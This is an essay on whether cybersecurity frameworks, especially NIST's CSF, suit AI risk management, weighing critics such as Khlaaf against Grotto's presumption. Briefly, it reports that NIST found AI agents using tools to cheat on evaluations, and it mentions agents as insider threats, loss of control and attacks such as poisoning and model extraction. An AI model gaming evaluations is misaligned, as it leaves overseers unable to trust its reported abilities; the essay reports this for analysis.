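# The case that cybersecurity is a sound model for AI risk frameworks

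## The frameworks and the comparison between them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes two guides to managing the risks of technology. The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), first issued in 2014, covers risks to computer systems and the information they hold. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), issued in 2023, covers the risks of artificial intelligence. Its form is much like the CSF's, with a handful of broad functions, each divided into results that an organisation should achieve by whatever means it chooses.

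Specialists disagree about whether frameworks modelled on cybersecurity suit AI. Critics argue that AI systems cause harm in ways that cybersecurity never had to handle, and NIST itself has listed ways in which AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. Defenders reply that the critics idealise cybersecurity. They point out that in practice organisations measured cyber risk badly too, attackers often got in through people, and single failures grew into disasters for many firms at once.

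### Two frameworks of similar build

The CSF began with an executive order in February 2013, when President Barack Obama directed NIST to work with industry on a framework for protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids, banks and water systems. NIST published version 1.0 a year later. Version 2.0, published in February 2024, addresses organisations of every kind and adds a function, Govern, to the original five. Govern covers policy, responsibility and oversight. Under Identify, an organisation works out what systems and data it has and what threatens them. Protect covers safeguards, Detect covers watching for attacks and failures, Respond covers handling incidents once they are noticed, and Recover covers returning to normal work.

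Congress called for the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023. It has four functions. Govern does much the same job as in the CSF, which added it a year after the AI RMF. Map means setting out what an AI system is for, who will use it and on whom, and what harm could follow. Measure means testing for those harms and tracking them. Manage means deciding which risks to deal with first, how to deal with them, and whether to use the system at all.

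The two lists of functions do not match exactly. The CSF has three functions that deal with incidents (Detect, Respond and Recover), and the AI RMF puts most of that work under Manage. The AI RMF also makes measurement a separate function, whereas the CSF treats risk assessment as one part of Identify. This emphasis fits the opening part of the AI RMF, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023). *Framing Risk* lists several difficulties in measuring AI risk, including the lack of agreed and verifiable methods.

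Both frameworks are voluntary, and both state outcomes instead of prescribing methods. A typical outcome in the CSF is that the organisation keeps an inventory of its software, and a typical one in the AI RMF is that the organisation has evaluated a system for bias and documented the results. The organisation decides how to keep the inventory and which test of bias to run. It also decides how much risk to accept, since NIST sets no risk tolerance in the AI RMF and expects organisations to define a reasonable one where law and industry guidelines do not.

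Both frameworks are general, so they use "profiles" to adapt their guidance to a particular industry, technology or organisation. A profile selects the outcomes that matter most there and adds advice on them. On 2 December 2026, for example, NIST (2026) released a second draft of a CSF profile for semiconductor manufacturers. In response to comments on the first draft, NIST stated more clearly, among other changes, that the profile is voluntary and not a regulation. The AI RMF has a profile for generative AI, which produces text and images.

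The frameworks also share a concept of risk. In the AI RMF, NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. For harmful events, it adapts the wording of Circular A-130, the White House budget office's policy on managing federal information, so the definition comes partly from information systems. The AI RMF covers a wider range of victims, from individuals, groups and organisations to society, the environment and the planet.

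### A revision under way, and a new word for AI

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF is the current one, but NIST is revising it because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its coming publications in slides of 27 March 2026, and the framework's website carries a notice that a new version is in progress. No draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The instruction concerns which harms the text mentions, not the four functions or the resemblance to the CSF, although NIST may change more than the White House asked.

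Recent US documents also use a different term for AI. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The White House said the new term better conveys the technology's promise and fast-growing capabilities, in a statement quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The order applies to correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, but agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislation on a federal definition of the new term.

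For now, the order defines super intelligence as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. A simple program for sorting job applications can therefore count as super intelligence. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" far more narrowly, to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond that of any human.

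Usage is mixed even within NIST. The agency's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last modified the day after the order and has the new term as its title, but it still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, a page describing a project to apply the CSF to AI, has a downloadable draft called *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*.

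### A hospital buys a diagnostic model

The dispute over the two frameworks depends on the difference between security and safety, which everyday English hardly separates. Security, in the narrow sense, means protecting a system from harm by its environment, usually by an attacker. Safety means protecting people and the environment from harm by the system. Security specialists commonly divide their task into protecting three properties of information: confidentiality (it stays secret), integrity (nobody alters it without permission) and availability (those who need it can use it).

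Suppose a hospital buys a model that reads chest X-rays and moves suspected collapsed lungs to the top of the radiologists' queue. If the hospital follows the CSF, its managers first decide who is responsible for the system's security and what to require of the vendor (Govern). The IT staff add the model, the image archive and the link to the vendor's servers to their inventory, and ask what could go wrong with each (Identify). A thief could copy the scans, which would breach confidentiality. An intruder could tamper with the scans or the model, which would breach integrity. Ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, could shut down the whole system, a loss of availability. So the staff restrict log-ins, encrypt the scans and keep backups (Protect), and they watch the network for unusual traffic (Detect). They also rehearse cutting the link to the vendor and sorting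 the queue by hand (Respond), then restoring the system from clean copies (Recover).

Using the AI RMF, the same managers decide who may switch the model off and who must hear about its mistakes (Govern). They write down what the model is for and which patients it will be used on, who may differ from those whose scans the vendor used to train it (Map). NIST stresses that a deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use, may not recognise risks in its particular use that the developer never considered. The developer may also measure risk differently from the deployer, or may not disclose how it does so.

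The staff then run the model on the hospital's own past scans and count the collapsed lungs it misses and the false alarms it raises, separately for different groups of patients and types of scanner (Measure). They also need to know how well the radiologists did without it, because NIST says a system meant to assist or replace human judgement needs a human baseline. They repeat the tests after installation, since results from a controlled trial may not hold on the wards. Finally, they decide whether the errors are tolerable, which cases a radiologist must always check, and what would make them withdraw the model (Manage). NIST advises organisations to safely stop using a system whose risks are unacceptable until they can manage those risks.

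Now suppose the model often misses collapsed lungs in patients who were lying down for the X-ray, though nobody has broken into the system. The scans are confidential, unaltered and available, so a hospital that had followed the CSF fully could still have overlooked the fault. The tests under the AI RMF's Measure function might have caught it if someone had thought to count those patients separately. But an intruder could also alter the model so that it misses the same lungs. In that case a security failure has caused a safety failure, and the hospital needs the CSF's safeguards to keep the intruder out and the AI RMF's tests to detect what the intruder did.

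Organisations that handle incidents face both kinds of problem. In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents. The resulting report, which NIST announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Misuse doesn't fit neatly into either narrow sense, because the person doing the harm may be an authorised user and the system may be working as its makers intended.

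### Three claims inside the analogy

The claim that cybersecurity is a sound model for AI risk can mean any of three things, and much of the argument about the analogy comes from confusing them.

One claim, the risk claim, is that AI and cybersecurity risks have similar causes and unfold in similar ways. This is true at least in part, though the likeness is a matter of degree. NIST lists risks that AI systems share with other software, including threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and its data, and weaknesses in the underlying software and hardware. But NIST also includes threats to civil liberties and rights among the possible harms of AI, and a system can violate someone's rights while its security is intact.

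The process claim is that the same way of managing risk suits both cybersecurity and AI. An organisation finds out what it has, judges how likely and how bad each possible harm is, treats the worst first, monitors the results, and makes corrections. NIST's guidance is based on the same assumption. In October 2026, NIST issued a draft, announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), that treats super intelligence, like cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains, as one branch of the risk from information and communications technology. The draft recommends combining information from all the branches and expressing it in common terms, such as money and reputation, so that executives can compare them.

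The process claim does not require the risks to be alike. The AI RMF takes its definition of risk management from ISO 31000, an international standard meant for risks of any sort, and a shipping company can run the same cycle for storms and piracy. This makes the claim easy to defend but rather weak support for the analogy, because if the cycle suits every risk, its suiting AI is little evidence for cybersecurity in particular as a model. The claim could still fail, since the cycle works only if an organisation can estimate its risks well enough to rank them and can say how much risk it will bear. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where people cannot settle how much risk to tolerate.

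The most concrete of the three claims is that the controls developed for cybersecurity also work for AI. A control is a technical or organisational safeguard, such as a password rule, a backup or a second signature on a payment. NIST has begun to build on this claim. According to the March slides, in January 2026 it published a draft outline of "control overlays" for AI, which adapt its existing catalogue of security and privacy controls (SP 800-53) to particular uses of AI. NIST has not assumed that the old controls will be enough. Its plan for securing AI data centres includes a search for places where existing standards fall short. It also invited public comment on possible gaps in existing cybersecurity approaches to AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal, and received about 400 submissions.

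A difference between AI and cybersecurity can defeat one of these claims without defeating the others. The lungs that the model misses when no intruder is involved count against the risk claim, but the hospital can still find and rank that risk along with its others, and its log-in rules still keep strangers away from the model. Engineers can often fix ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines, but a model's behaviour comes from numbers learned in training, and there may be no faulty line to rewrite. That weakens one familiar control, the software patch, but it gives the hospital no reason to stop keeping an inventory or testing what it buys. If nobody could estimate the chance of some AI catastrophe even roughly, that would count against the process claim, at the step where an organisation ranks its risks, but encryption would work as well as before.

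The defenders add a further condition in reply, that a feature of AI risk separates it from cyber risk only if cyber risk lacks that feature in practice, and not just in textbooks. Suppose organisations cannot reliably quantify the risk from an AI system. If they could never reliably quantify the risk of a break-in either, and bought firewalls and trained their staff anyway, then both fields share the problem and it is no reason to keep their frameworks apart.

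## How critics say AI risk differs from cyber risk

Critics of the analogy often begin with failures like the hospital's, where a model causes harm without being attacked. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) builds a general argument on such cases. Heidy Khlaaf wrote it for Trail of Bits, a company that reviews the security of other firms' software, so the objection comes from within the security industry.

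### Threats to a system and hazards from it

Khlaaf starts from the narrow senses of security and safety, which lead specialists in the two fields to look for different things. A security team usually finds risks by threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system, where they could get in and what they could steal, alter or shut down. A safety engineer looks for hazards, conditions that can lead the system to cause harm, and judges how severe and likely each one is. Khlaaf's example is a language model whose text is biased in ways that harm some groups and benefit others. She rates the severity as critical and puts the likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. A threat modeller could list every way to attack that model and still miss the bias, because no attacker is involved.

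An AI system can also cause harm without malfunctioning. Khlaaf describes a self-driving car that must move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet that requirement by cutting in front of other drivers, so its engineers need a separate safety requirement. Hers forbids the car from crossing a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner harder than a set limit. She uses the example against AI researchers who equate safety with a system doing what its makers intend, but it also counts against a purely security-minded approach, because even perfect protection from hackers would not stop the car from cutting in.

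Khlaaf also criticises particular security techniques that AI developers have borrowed. Some people have proposed "bug bounties" for AI, which would pay outsiders to report harms and rank the reports with a security scoring scheme called DREAD. DREAD's criteria include how easily an attacker could discover a weakness and how easily they could exploit it. These two criteria make no sense for the collapsed lungs that the hospital's model misses, since nobody is exploiting anything. Khlaaf herself objects that DREAD and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for software flaws, rate vulnerabilities one by one and do not model what could go wrong in the design of the whole system. She adds that security threat scores are subjective and were not developed with academic rigour, a criticism that applies to their use in cybersecurity as well as in AI.

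Khlaaf also objects to how AI developers use the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term has come to mean prompting a language model until it produces something harmful, after which the developer adjusts the model. Khlaaf says this explores the harm a model might do but does not measure its readiness to resist an attack. She would call it boundary testing or stress testing, which means trying unusual inputs to find unknown ways of failing. She objects to the name because customers who hear that a model has passed red teaming may believe it has met an established security standard.

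Khlaaf accepts that threat modelling can help prevent attacks on a model's confidentiality, integrity and availability, including attacks that manipulate the model to cause harm. She also notes that privacy matters in both fields. She would keep the threat model but put it inside a wider safety assessment, where a threat counts as one type of hazard. The hospital would then list a tampered model and a badly trained one together, as two causes of the same missed lung diagnoses.

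### Assessing risks and managing them

Khlaaf also finds fault with methods from fields other than cybersecurity. Hardware engineers can measure how often a part fails at random, but software failures come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do, so engineers can learn little about them from the failure rates of parts. She prefers the methods of system safety engineering, such as those in the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, but sees two problems with applying them to AI. Engineers cannot quantify new and unpredictable AI failures as they do failures in control systems, which makes it hard to decide how much risk to tolerate. And many of the techniques that give them confidence in ordinary software, such as mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, do not carry over to machine learning, where the developer designs how a model learns but does not determine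 what it will learn.

Her proposed remedy comes from self-driving cars. Before assessing the risks, the developer or user writes down the "operational design domain", the conditions in which the system is meant to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. A general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for each intended use, much as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. The hospital might specify adult patients, certain scanners and X-rays taken standing up. Using the model on patients lying down would then clearly require a new assessment.

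These criticisms do not establish whether an organisation should use the CSF as a template. Khlaaf distinguishes risk assessment, a systematic method for finding and evaluating a system's risks, from risk management, the continuous process by which an organisation deals with all its risks. Risk assessment is one component of risk management, and she excludes risk management frameworks from the scope of her paper. The CSF and the AI RMF are both risk management frameworks.

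Khlaaf therefore does not show that the CSF is a bad model for the AI RMF. Her argument is strong against the risk claim, because she identifies harms that arise without any threat to the system. It also counts against the controls claim, if that claim covers techniques such as threat scoring as well as safeguards. To use it against the process claim, a critic must add that a framework shaped like the CSF will lead organisations to rely on security methods when they assess AI. That could well happen if a company hands the AI RMF to its security department, but Khlaaf offers no evidence that it does. She comes closest to challenging the process claim when she says that tolerable risk is hard to determine, because the process depends on determining it.

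Her employer, Trail of Bits, drew a fairly mild conclusion from the paper. In its announcement, *We need a new way to measure AI security*, the company said that suitable techniques already existed and only needed adapting to AI.

### Accident and intent

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead distinguish safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

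They illustrate the difference with a message, *m*, that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice also sends a checksum, a short number calculated from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives. If his result differs from Alice's number, he knows something went wrong on the way.

The checksum is useless against Eve, who wants to deceive Bob. She can replace the message with her own, calculate a new checksum by the same public rule and send both, and Bob's check will succeed. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on the message and a secret key, *k*, that only she and Bob know. Without the key, Eve cannot produce the right code for an altered message.

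Both codes are short numbers attached to a message, but one protects against accident and the other against malice. Lin and colleagues argue that AI likewise needs a separate set of tools for each. If a model misreads an X-ray because of a flaw in the image, the remedy is better testing and more robust models. If someone has corrupted the training data to skew the diagnoses, the hospital needs to check where the data came from and who could change it. Neither code would help Bob if Alice's original message were wrong. A message authentication code would only confirm that the mistake came from Alice, just as good security can confirm that a badly trained model is the one the vendor supplied.

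Khlaaf's test and that of Lin and colleagues often classify a problem the same way, but not always. Noise on a line is an environmental condition that damages a message, so it is a security problem by Khlaaf's test and a safety problem by Lin and colleagues'. The disagreement over misuse is more important. If a criminal persuades an intact chatbot to write malicious software, the harm passes from the system to the world, so Khlaaf's definition makes it a safety problem, but Lin and colleagues class deliberate misuse under security. The analogy with cybersecurity therefore looks better under their division, which counts a large share of the harm that people do with AI as security, than under Khlaaf's, which excludes much of it.

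Lin and colleagues also concede that organisations should manage safety and security in a unified framework, and they name the AI RMF as a key resource for this. One reason is that a security failure can cause a safety failure, as with the hospital's tampered model. The two aims can also conflict. Training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs, and separate safety and security teams can easily miss this trade-off.

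### NIST's list of differences

Critics can also cite Appendix B of NIST's AI RMF, which lists 14 risks that are new or greater in AI systems than in traditional software. The appendix compares AI with software in general, not with cybersecurity, and some of the differences may be only of degree. But traditional software is much of what cybersecurity protects, and several of the differences affect how well people can know what they are protecting.

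The largest group of differences concerns data. The data used to build a system may not represent the setting in which people use it, and there may be no "ground truth", or correct answer, against which to check the results, as when radiologists disagree about a faint shadow. Training data can also go out of date, and deliberate or accidental changes during training can fundamentally alter how a system performs. NIST also includes AI's heavy dependence on large and complex data, and the risk to privacy from its ability to combine them. Programmers write the rules of a conventional program, but a machine-learning system derives its rules from data, so faults in the data become faults in the rules.

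Such faults are hard to find because AI systems are opaque. A system may contain billions or trillions of decision points, and NIST says developers can document their AI work as thoroughly as traditional engineering requires only in the simplest cases. Many developers also start from a pre-trained model that someone else has built. This can improve performance, but it adds statistical uncertainty and makes bias harder to manage.

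Testing does not make up for this. NIST calls AI testing standards underdeveloped and says developers have difficulty deciding what to test, because AI systems are not subject to the same controls as traditional code. AI may also need more frequent maintenance because of drift, the growing mismatch between what a model learned and the conditions in which it works. The hospital could test its model thoroughly in January, buy new scanners, and find the test results out of date by summer.

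Large models can also have emergent properties, which are abilities or behaviors that appear with scale and that nobody designed. NIST says the resulting failures are harder to predict, and that an AI system's side effects can be predicted or detected only by statistical measures. Commenting on the second draft of NIST's AI RMF, researchers affiliated with UC Berkeley agreed that emergent properties call for particular approaches. The remaining item on the list is the computing needed to develop AI and its effect on the environment, a harm that even a perfectly secure system causes.

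NIST then names five things that the frameworks and guidance available before January 2023 were "unable to" do:

- manage harmful bias adequately;
- confront the risks of generative AI;
- deal comprehensively with attacks on machine learning, such as evasion (altering an input so that the model misreads it), model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data);
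- account for the complex attack surface of AI systems, meaning all the points, technical and human, at which an attacker can try to enter or influence them;
- consider the risks of AI from third parties, of models adapted from one field to another, and of uses for which nobody intended them.

The third and fourth of these are security gaps, and so is part of the fifth, because NIST mentions training outside an organisation's security controls. In these cases NIST was complaining that security guidance was incomplete, which is no reason to think security is the wrong model. It has since worked on the problem, and on 9 November 2026 it released a draft classification of attacks on machine learning and measures against them, with a focus on AI agents (NIST, 2026). Bias is a different kind of problem, because work on attacks would not remove it.

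In the appendix, NIST also suggests the CSF as a source of guidance on AI security, while saying that the frameworks differ significantly because they address different domains. It concedes that the risks of traditional software, like those of AI, can spread across organisations and affect society.

In Appendix C, NIST says that in some tasks, such as judging images, an AI system can amplify a person's biases, so that the two together reach more biased decisions than either would alone. People also interpret the same output differently, and NIST wants more research on how far they feel able to challenge it. The hospital could therefore test its model and its radiologists separately, find both satisfactory, and still get poor diagnoses when they work together. NIST doesn't contrast this with cybersecurity, but a critic can argue that if much of the harm from AI comes from how people use and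 trust it, a framework for protecting machines will miss that harm.

### Objections from people applying the CSF to AI

On 14 January 2026 NIST held a workshop on its draft profile for applying the CSF to AI. By NIST's account, participants supported the project. NIST's slides, *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), record earlier advice from the cybersecurity community not to "reinvent the wheel" but to build on existing frameworks and identify what is new. The difficulties participants reported deserve attention partly because they were trying to make the analogy work. These difficulties make it harder to assume, as security teams like to, that a system behaves predictably, has stable boundaries and is under a person's command.

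A team can rely on tests of a program that behaves predictably. Workshop participants described testing and managing AI as a common challenge, and agents make it harder. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, told the workshop that agents face some of the same threats as traditional software, but that others arise from combining a model's outputs with software tools. A chatbot that misunderstands a hospital clerk gives a bad answer, whereas an agent with access to the booking system might cancel a morning's appointments. The centre had also found agents using their tools to cheat on evaluations, so a good score may not show that an agent can do the task, let alone behave well at work.

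Stable boundaries matter because a team following the CSF begins with an inventory of what it has to protect. In working sessions before the "Cyber AI Profile" workshop, people told NIST that they struggled to identify when products contained AI and that assets were hard to protect in a changing environment. Workshop participants also raised "shadow AI", the AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. The official report, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), lists AI attack surfaces and governance problems among the main themes.

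Security teams have long given people accounts and permissions and held them responsible for what they did. An AI agent may act on behalf of a person or another agent, and it can do a great deal before anyone looks. Participants described AI itself as a possible insider threat, a term security specialists normally use for disloyal or careless employees. They said keeping a "human in the loop", someone who oversees the system's work, was still the standard way to ensure accountability. But NIST also recorded open questions about who should be held responsible for the results.

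Participants in the working sessions concluded that some problems on their list were long-standing ones that AI magnifies, such as knowing what data an organisation holds. Critics also object that people disagree about what counts as a harm from AI, and that developers replace their models so quickly that detailed guidance soon goes out of date.

### Open-ended systems and irreversible harm

Another argument for critics is that the most serious AI risks are hard to calculate. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to ask how anyone could calculate the risk of AI-assisted cyber or biological attacks, or of some kinds of loss of control over AI. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify how a reactor or an aircraft might fail and set bounds on the possibilities. Jackson and colleagues say this does not hold for the most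 advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and operate in open-ended settings.

Critics also find cybersecurity's methods insufficient. The most mature of these, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), divides a risk into how often attackers will try, how vulnerable the target is and how much a loss would cost. An analyst estimates a range for each, and a computer combines the ranges in many simulated trials. Jackson and colleagues say that FAIR and related tools suit human attackers whose characteristics are fairly stable, but leave out AI systems that mount attacks themselves. They say the tools also cannot represent rapid improvements in AI abilities, which can make a flaw that few people could exploit last year easy to exploit now. If they are right, AI risk managers would be borrowing methods that AI is already making outdated in cybersecurity itself.

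Catastrophic AI risks are also hard to assess because they lack precedents. Researchers have written detailed scenarios of large-scale or irreversible harm from AI, but Jackson and colleagues find few methods for assigning probabilities to them or comparing their importance. Some risks may not belong in a ranking. The treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat certain risks as intolerable and prohibit them rather than manage them, and some AI researchers want similar "red lines". This view directly challenges the process claim, because the usual cycle relies on an organisation accepting a risk, observing the results and correcting its mistakes, and irreversible harm can't be corrected.

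In 2021, before NIST had drafted the AI RMF, Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues asked the agency to keep its focus on risks to society as a whole, including global catastrophic risks. The critics do not reject cybersecurity entirely, though. Jackson and colleagues include it among five research traditions that a better method should draw on, and say that none of the five is enough alone.

### The claimed differences and what they threaten

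Critics base most of their case on five claimed differences between AI risk and cyber risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* describes measurement difficulties that support the first. The AI researcher Quintin Pope has argued for the last, saying that security thinking assumes an adversary whom AI developers mostly do not face. The five differences challenge more than one part of the analogy.

| Claimed difference | The critics' case | Which claim it threatens |
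|---|---|---|
| Measurement | AI failures are too new, varied and open-ended for anyone to estimate their likelihood and severity reliably. | The process claim, because an organisation must estimate its risks to rank them and decide which to accept. |
| People | Harm from AI depends on how people use and trust a system, whereas cybersecurity protects machines and data. | The risk claim, and the controls claim where the safeguards are purely technical. |
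| Catastrophe | AI could cause irreversible harm on a scale for which cybersecurity offers no precedent. | The risk claim, and the process claim if some risks are too grave to accept or to learn from by experience. |
| Fit of controls | Safeguards made for ordinary software do not suit systems that learn from data, behave unpredictably or act for themselves. | The controls claim. |
| Absence of an attacker | An AI system can do harm while working as designed, with its security intact. | The risk claim, and the controls claim where a safeguard works only by stopping an attacker. |

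## The case for treating AI risk as an extension of digital risk

AI may not need its own guidance even if its risks differ from cyber risks. In September 2021, when NIST was collecting advice for the future AI RMF, Grotto, Falco and Maifeld-Carucci urged it in *Response to "Request for Information"* to adopt a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks extend those of other digital technologies. NIST would then assume that AI needs no separate guidance until someone proves that it does.

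The term "rebuttable presumption" comes from law, where it means something a court treats as true until someone shows otherwise. For example, many courts presume that a correctly addressed and stamped letter arrived, so a person who denies receiving it has to produce evidence.

Andrew Grotto, a research fellow at Stanford, had directed cybersecurity policy at the White House under Presidents Obama and Trump. He had also helped guide the development of the CSF, according to *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. This gave him firsthand knowledge of the CSF and some reason to think well of it. NIST paid for part of the research.

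### Reform first, new guidance last

Grotto and colleagues proposed that policymakers start from the laws, standards and guidelines that already govern digital technology. If AI exposes a weakness in these, policymakers would first try to reform them, so that the change also improves the management of other technologies. They would write new guidance only if reform proves "intractable", and would make it fit with the existing laws, standards and guidelines.

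Take the hospital whose model misses collapsed lungs in patients who were lying down. Under this proposal, regulators would first ask whether they could amend existing rules for medical software to require vendors to report results separately for such patients. If so, they would do that, and the reports would also reveal the same fault in older software that contains no AI. They would write a separate rule for AI only if no amendment would work.

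One reason to treat AI risk as an extension of digital risk is that AI rarely works alone. A hospital's AI model, for example, relies on an ordinary archive, network and screen to receive scans and display results. If one team manages "AI risk" and another manages the rest, each may assume the other is responsible for the connections between the model and these systems. Grotto and colleagues therefore thought that when Congress asked NIST for an AI framework, it had in effect asked for a framework for digital risk in general.

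Another reason is that the risks of a new technology can predate it. Grotto told Stanford HAI that credit scoring could harm people because of their race or sex long before lenders used AI. He also pointed out that courts already had ways to assign liability for accidents involving automated machines, though they might have to update the rules for self-driving cars.

Grotto and colleagues also feared that a separate framework would lose contact with existing law. Their example was the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021. The proposal called for developers to use data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", which Grotto and colleagues considered too general to act on. It also left unclear how the new rules related to EU law on data protection, network security and the resilience of financial firms. (The EU amended the proposal before adopting it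 in 2024.) But vagueness is a different problem from isolation. A separate AI rule could be precise, and the CSF states its outcomes in general terms even though it is not isolated.

Grotto and colleagues expected NIST to find "substantial gaps" in existing guidance. One company may own the data behind an AI system and another the algorithm, which complicates liability and insurance. It can also be unclear who is the customer and who is the vendor. A system in use may have unforeseen side effects and make decisions that are hard to explain. Grotto and colleagues accepted that such features might require new categories and methods of measurement.

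Grotto also conceded to Stanford HAI that a weakness, such as a face-recognition model's trouble with slightly distorted images, can come from how the model learned its task, in which case the vendor has nothing to patch.

### What would rebut the presumption

A presumption in favor of existing guidance matters most when evidence is thin, as it often is with AI. It means that a committee keeps the existing guidance when it is unsure, which stops it from writing new guidance whenever a difference between AI and older software seems plausible.

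Whether that is a good rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If NIST writes an AI framework that nobody needed, companies fill in two sets of forms and sometimes receive conflicting advice. If it relies on old guidance that doesn't work, people suffer harm until someone proves that the guidance has failed. For a chatbot that handles customers' addresses carelessly, the two mistakes may be similarly bad, so existing privacy rules are a sensible place to start. For irreversible harm, the second mistake is far worse, and decisive proof might come only from the disaster itself. The presumption is therefore weakest for the catastrophic risks that worry many of the critics.

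Grotto and colleagues do not say how much evidence would rebut the presumption or who would judge it. Their order of steps implies that a difference alone is not enough, because a critic would also have to show that reform cannot deal with it. The usual remedy, a vendor patch, is not available for the weakness in the hospital's model, but the hospital could still record the flaw, limit who can send images to the model and have a radiologist check doubtful results. Hospitals already take similar precautions with old scanners whose makers no longer issue updates. This difference therefore calls for reform but does not rebut the presumption.

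The claim that AI risk is an extension of digital risk may be too easy to defend. Grotto and colleagues count job losses, automated weapons and growing inequality among the existing risks that AI compounds by changing their scale or scope. Almost any risk has a predecessor when described that broadly. A fairer test is whether the existing safeguard still works at the new scale. A bank clerk who can review 20 unusual payments a day cannot review the 20,000 that a fleet of AI agents might make, and telling the clerk to be more careful would not help. If nobody could find another way to check the payments, the bank would have a case for new guidance, even though fraud is an old risk.

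"Digital risk" is also much broader than cyber risk. It includes privacy law, fair-lending rules and product liability, which address many harms that involve no attacker. Khlaaf's distinction between safety and security therefore barely weakens the presumption. But for the same reason, the presumption only modestly supports cybersecurity as a model. A regulator could accept everything in the letter and still conclude that medical device law is the best existing template for a medical AI system.

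The letter came more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Grotto's examples from that year (credit scoring, face recognition and self-driving cars) each have a single purpose. General-purpose models make the argument harder to apply, because much existing guidance is organised by use. One model might both draft loan letters and summarise X-ray reports, and it isn't obvious whose rules its developer should ask to reform. If the model could also help someone make a biological weapon, the closest precedents are in biosecurity, not digital guidance. But agents strengthen the argument that AI is part of ordinary systems, because they act through email accounts, databases and payment software that organisations already have to protect.

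NIST published a separate AI framework in 2023 instead of following the advice literally, but gave it a form similar to that of the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). NIST's October 2026 draft treats superintelligence as one branch of technology risk, which is close to what Grotto and colleagues wanted.

### Three borrowings for the most advanced models

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the catastrophic risks that are hard to reconcile with the presumption that AI resembles older technology. Ee and colleagues wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, about "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. They compared several fields that manage dangerous technology to see which offered the most useful lessons, rather than presuming the resemblance.

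The case starts from "defence in depth", the principle that safety should never depend on a single layer of protection. In 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs. One began its detonation sequence, and three of its four safety mechanisms failed or were disabled. The fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion.

Nuclear power is the best-known application of defence in depth, but Ee and colleagues rejected it as a template. Reactors follow a few well-understood designs, and serious accidents tend to develop in a standard order. Neither is true of frontier AI. Cybersecurity seemed closer, because its systems change quickly, researchers disclose about 20,000 new vulnerabilities a year, and attackers look for weak points. Only the last of these similarities is limited to deliberate misuse and attack.

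Ee and colleagues took three approaches from cybersecurity and applied two of them to the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made at the White House in July 2023.

The functional approach, used by both the CSF and the AI RMF, lists the kinds of work an organisation must do. When Ee and colleagues sorted the commitments under the AI RMF's four functions, they found a good deal under Map and Measure but little under Manage. For example, the companies had promised to test their models before release, but not that the results would affect the decision to release them. None of the four functions covered the companies' promise to protect their model weights from theft, so Ee and colleagues assigned it to the CSF.

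The lifecycle approach is a way to work out what should happen at each stage of a system's life, from planning to use. Software companies use it to "shift left", which means dealing with security early, when faults are cheaper to fix. Ee and colleagues divided the making of a frontier model into six stages and found that most of the commitments came in the later ones, especially testing. Developers could do more at the start. They might, for instance, keep the training data free of research on making pathogens more dangerous, because it is very hard to reliably remove knowledge from a trained model.

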